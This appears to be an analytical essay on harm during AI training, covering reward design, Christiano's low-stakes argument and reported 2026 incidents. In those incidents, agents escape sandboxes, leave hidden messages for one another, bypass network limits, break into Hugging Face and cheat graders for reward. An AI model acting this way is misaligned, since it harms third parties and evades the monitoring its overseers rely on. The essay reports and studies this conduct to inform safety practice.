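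An accepted suggestion earned 0.75, a rejected one lost 0.25, and showing nothing scored 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion is worth

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so an optimal policy shows only suggestions with a better than 25% chance of acceptance. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Real programmers put up with the learner's mistakes here, but they can dismiss a bad suggestion in a moment, and a better model could arrive within hours. A flaw in the reward would last much longer. With these reward values, a suggestion with a hidden bug earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it, and more training won't change that.

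### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Cursor's editor comes close to the low-stakes setting that Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, defined in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He wanted to work on finding a good objective without also having to ensure that a system pursues it reliably in every situation, so he needed to define precisely when the two problems separate. He called a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

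The argument for setting aside harm during training is that a system with a good reward function will sometimes behave badly in a new situation, but it will then earn a low reward, the designers will train it on the new data, and it will improve before its bad decisions do much harm. On this view, any harm that persists must come from the reward function, since retraining removes the rest.

Suppose a robot carries drinks past some cheap glasses 100,000 times over its working life and meets 20 new situations in which it goes wrong. Each time, it breaks a glass on 50 crossings before the designer retrains it, which fixes that mistake for good. It breaks 20 × 50 = 1,000 glasses in total, or one per hundred crossings. A second robot has a reward function that leaves out the glasses, and its quickest route always goes through one. It breaks 100,000 glasses over the same number of crossings, and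 retraining it with the same reward function doesn't help.

The argument applies not only to random exploration but also to a robot that has learned the wrong goal, provided that its mistakes lower its reward and the designer keeps training it. It even applies to a system that behaves well only until people trust it, because the designers can correct the change with further training. For this, Christiano requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources from people. This is a much better defence of concentrating on the reward than calling everything else safe exploration, as Lindner and colleagues do, because Christiano states what has to be true of the world for the defence to hold.

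If the owner has only one vase and can't replace it, the robot's first mistake causes the entire loss, which can't be averaged out over a long run. Christiano treats decisions that aren't low-stakes as a separate problem.

Low stakes can also be hard to recognize in advance. Decisions that do no harm one at a time may cause harm together, for instance if one agent leaves behind something that another can use. Fast retraining helps only if somebody notices the problem and acts on it. A mistake that barely affects the developer may also seriously harm someone else.

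### Language-model agents in training

AI companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents, which write software or search for information over many steps. The agents usually practise in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer that limits what their actions can affect. Like a simulator, a sandbox is supposed to ensure that harmful actions during training have little real effect.

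In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many of the training environments gave agents no internet access and no way to communicate with each other. The agents found ways to do both through a shared internal service. They left messages there about what they had found, which did no damage by themselves but helped other agents get out.

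An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. When a security team responded to an outage of the service in early July, the leaders in charge didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. The correction took weeks, even though retraining a model may take hours.

The next training incident that OpenAI described in detail was on September 20. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent working on a search task got unrelated results from its search tool, then got past the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) notes that monitoring flagged the behaviour in under 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and people stopped it about two and a half hours after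 a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

The questions probably did little harm. But OpenAI's wider review found activity that had affected outsiders, some of it listed in *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Agents had bypassed access controls and posted material that site owners might have to clean up. Some had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The notices cover both training and evaluation, so it is unclear from them how much of the harm happened while a model was learning.

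### The evaluations were a different case

The best-known incident of the year happened in a security evaluation rather than in training. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, and the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic's three incidents, which it reported on July 30, also took place in security evaluations, in an outside company's test environment that had mistakenly been left open to the internet. A model's parameters don't change during an evaluation, so the damage came from what the models had already learned and wasn't the harm from exploration that Lindner and colleagues set aside.

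The companies also hadn't released the models for use in this form, so stopping the learning before release didn't keep the agents away from other people's computers. Anyone who counts only harm in training and harm in deployment will miss these cases.

OpenAI found that in one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files or probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behavior, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to do similar things in the July evaluation. In Christiano's terms, the stakes of a training episode include whatever the model later does because of it.

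### What the companies changed

After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools. It resumed reinforcement learning on October 1, after 11 days. During the pause, it set teams of agents to look for ways out of its own sandboxes, where it had kept a few connections for measurement, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying the agents found flaws in "almost every one of these services". OpenAI says it has made repairs and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

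According to Radar Digital, all of OpenAI's reinforcement learning for frontier models now uses a stored, offline copy of web pages. This is an attempt to turn the sandbox back into a proper simulator, but it brings back the simulator's usual weakness, because a stored page can't react to an agent's actions the way a live service can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment.

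OpenAI had also published guidelines in September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, like those engineers prepare in aviation and nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes the proposal, which covers reinforcement learning but not deployment. Under the proposal, developers would avoid rewarding agents for cheating, contain them, and monitor them in real time. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", so the proposal is more a plan than a description of current practice.

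IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the same guidelines, several senior managers could each veto a training run, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. Read literally, the second rule wouldn't have stopped the September run, because a reviewer did acknowledge that alert.

In the spring, Anthropic froze changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could collect by cheating, and put those back only after fixing them. In the summer, it paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. Most of the training was running again by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or a better monitor.

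A monitor is harder to use in training than in an evaluation. In an evaluation, Anthropic's monitor can block an attempted escape, end the task and alert a person. If the same monitor ends an episode in training, the agent may lose reward and learn to avoid the monitor instead of learning not to escape. Anthropic says it modified the training version to avoid encouraging this. For a similar reason, OpenAI's guidelines advise against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, which people use to detect cheating.

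These measures can put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (December 2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that its pause had this effect and that it couldn't tell whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. But ignoring harm in training may also become expensive. California sued OpenAI in November, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* lists the September training run among the incidents in the complaint. No court has tested the allegations.

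### Reward or learning in the 2026 incidents

OpenAI gives different explanations for different behaviour in the same training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software. It broke into the original through the test interface, copied it and received a high reward. By the oracle's test, cheating like this is tied to the reward function, at least on tasks where it earned a higher reward than honest work.

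OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began because agents generalized from other tasks in which they were supposed to work together. That would make it a product of the learning process. But serious cases became more common during a run, as one would expect if communicating also helped agents earn reward. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to compare the rewards of agents that communicated with those of agents that didn't.

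Impossible tasks are easier to classify. Anthropic found that misaligned behaviour comes disproportionately from training environments where a model can cheat or can't succeed without cheating. If honest failure on such an impossible task earns nothing, the best return without cheating is S = 0, so any positive reward for cheating makes H greater than S. Maximising the reward then requires the harm, however well the model learns.

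Anthropic also trained a large model on 80 of its own environments that had either let a model cheat in a real training run or been found in review to be open to cheating. In simulated security tests, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree. So training on flawed environments can produce this kind of behaviour, but the experiment changed the rewards and the situations together. It didn't include a model trained on the same 80 tasks with the rewards corrected. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of its incidents.

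The July evaluation shows why the score alone may not explain an agent's behaviour. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the grader also checked how they had found it. An oracle that knew how the grader worked would have stopped days earlier, though it might have continued if it had to guess.

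METR (2026), a report by an organization that evaluates AI models, gives an independent account of the agents' behaviour. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI but focused mostly on July 7 to 13, when the evaluation was under way. Outsiders depend much more on OpenAI's own account for the training runs in May and June.

A reward function can penalise a behaviour and still leave it optimal if the penalty is too small, as the vase showed at c = 1. Suppose an answer found by breaking the rules is worth 10 and the grader notices the violation half the time. A penalty of 15 lowers the expected reward by only 7.5, so an optimal policy still breaks the rules. The penalty has to exceed 20 to change that. The September incident looks like the clearest case against the learning process, because OpenAI said that "the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour", but its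 statement doesn't include the size of the penalty or the chance of detection.

Under the low-stakes argument, more training would be the right response if the penalty was large enough, since a correct reward should eventually remove the behaviour. But OpenAI closed the gap in its network and decided not to resume training that model.
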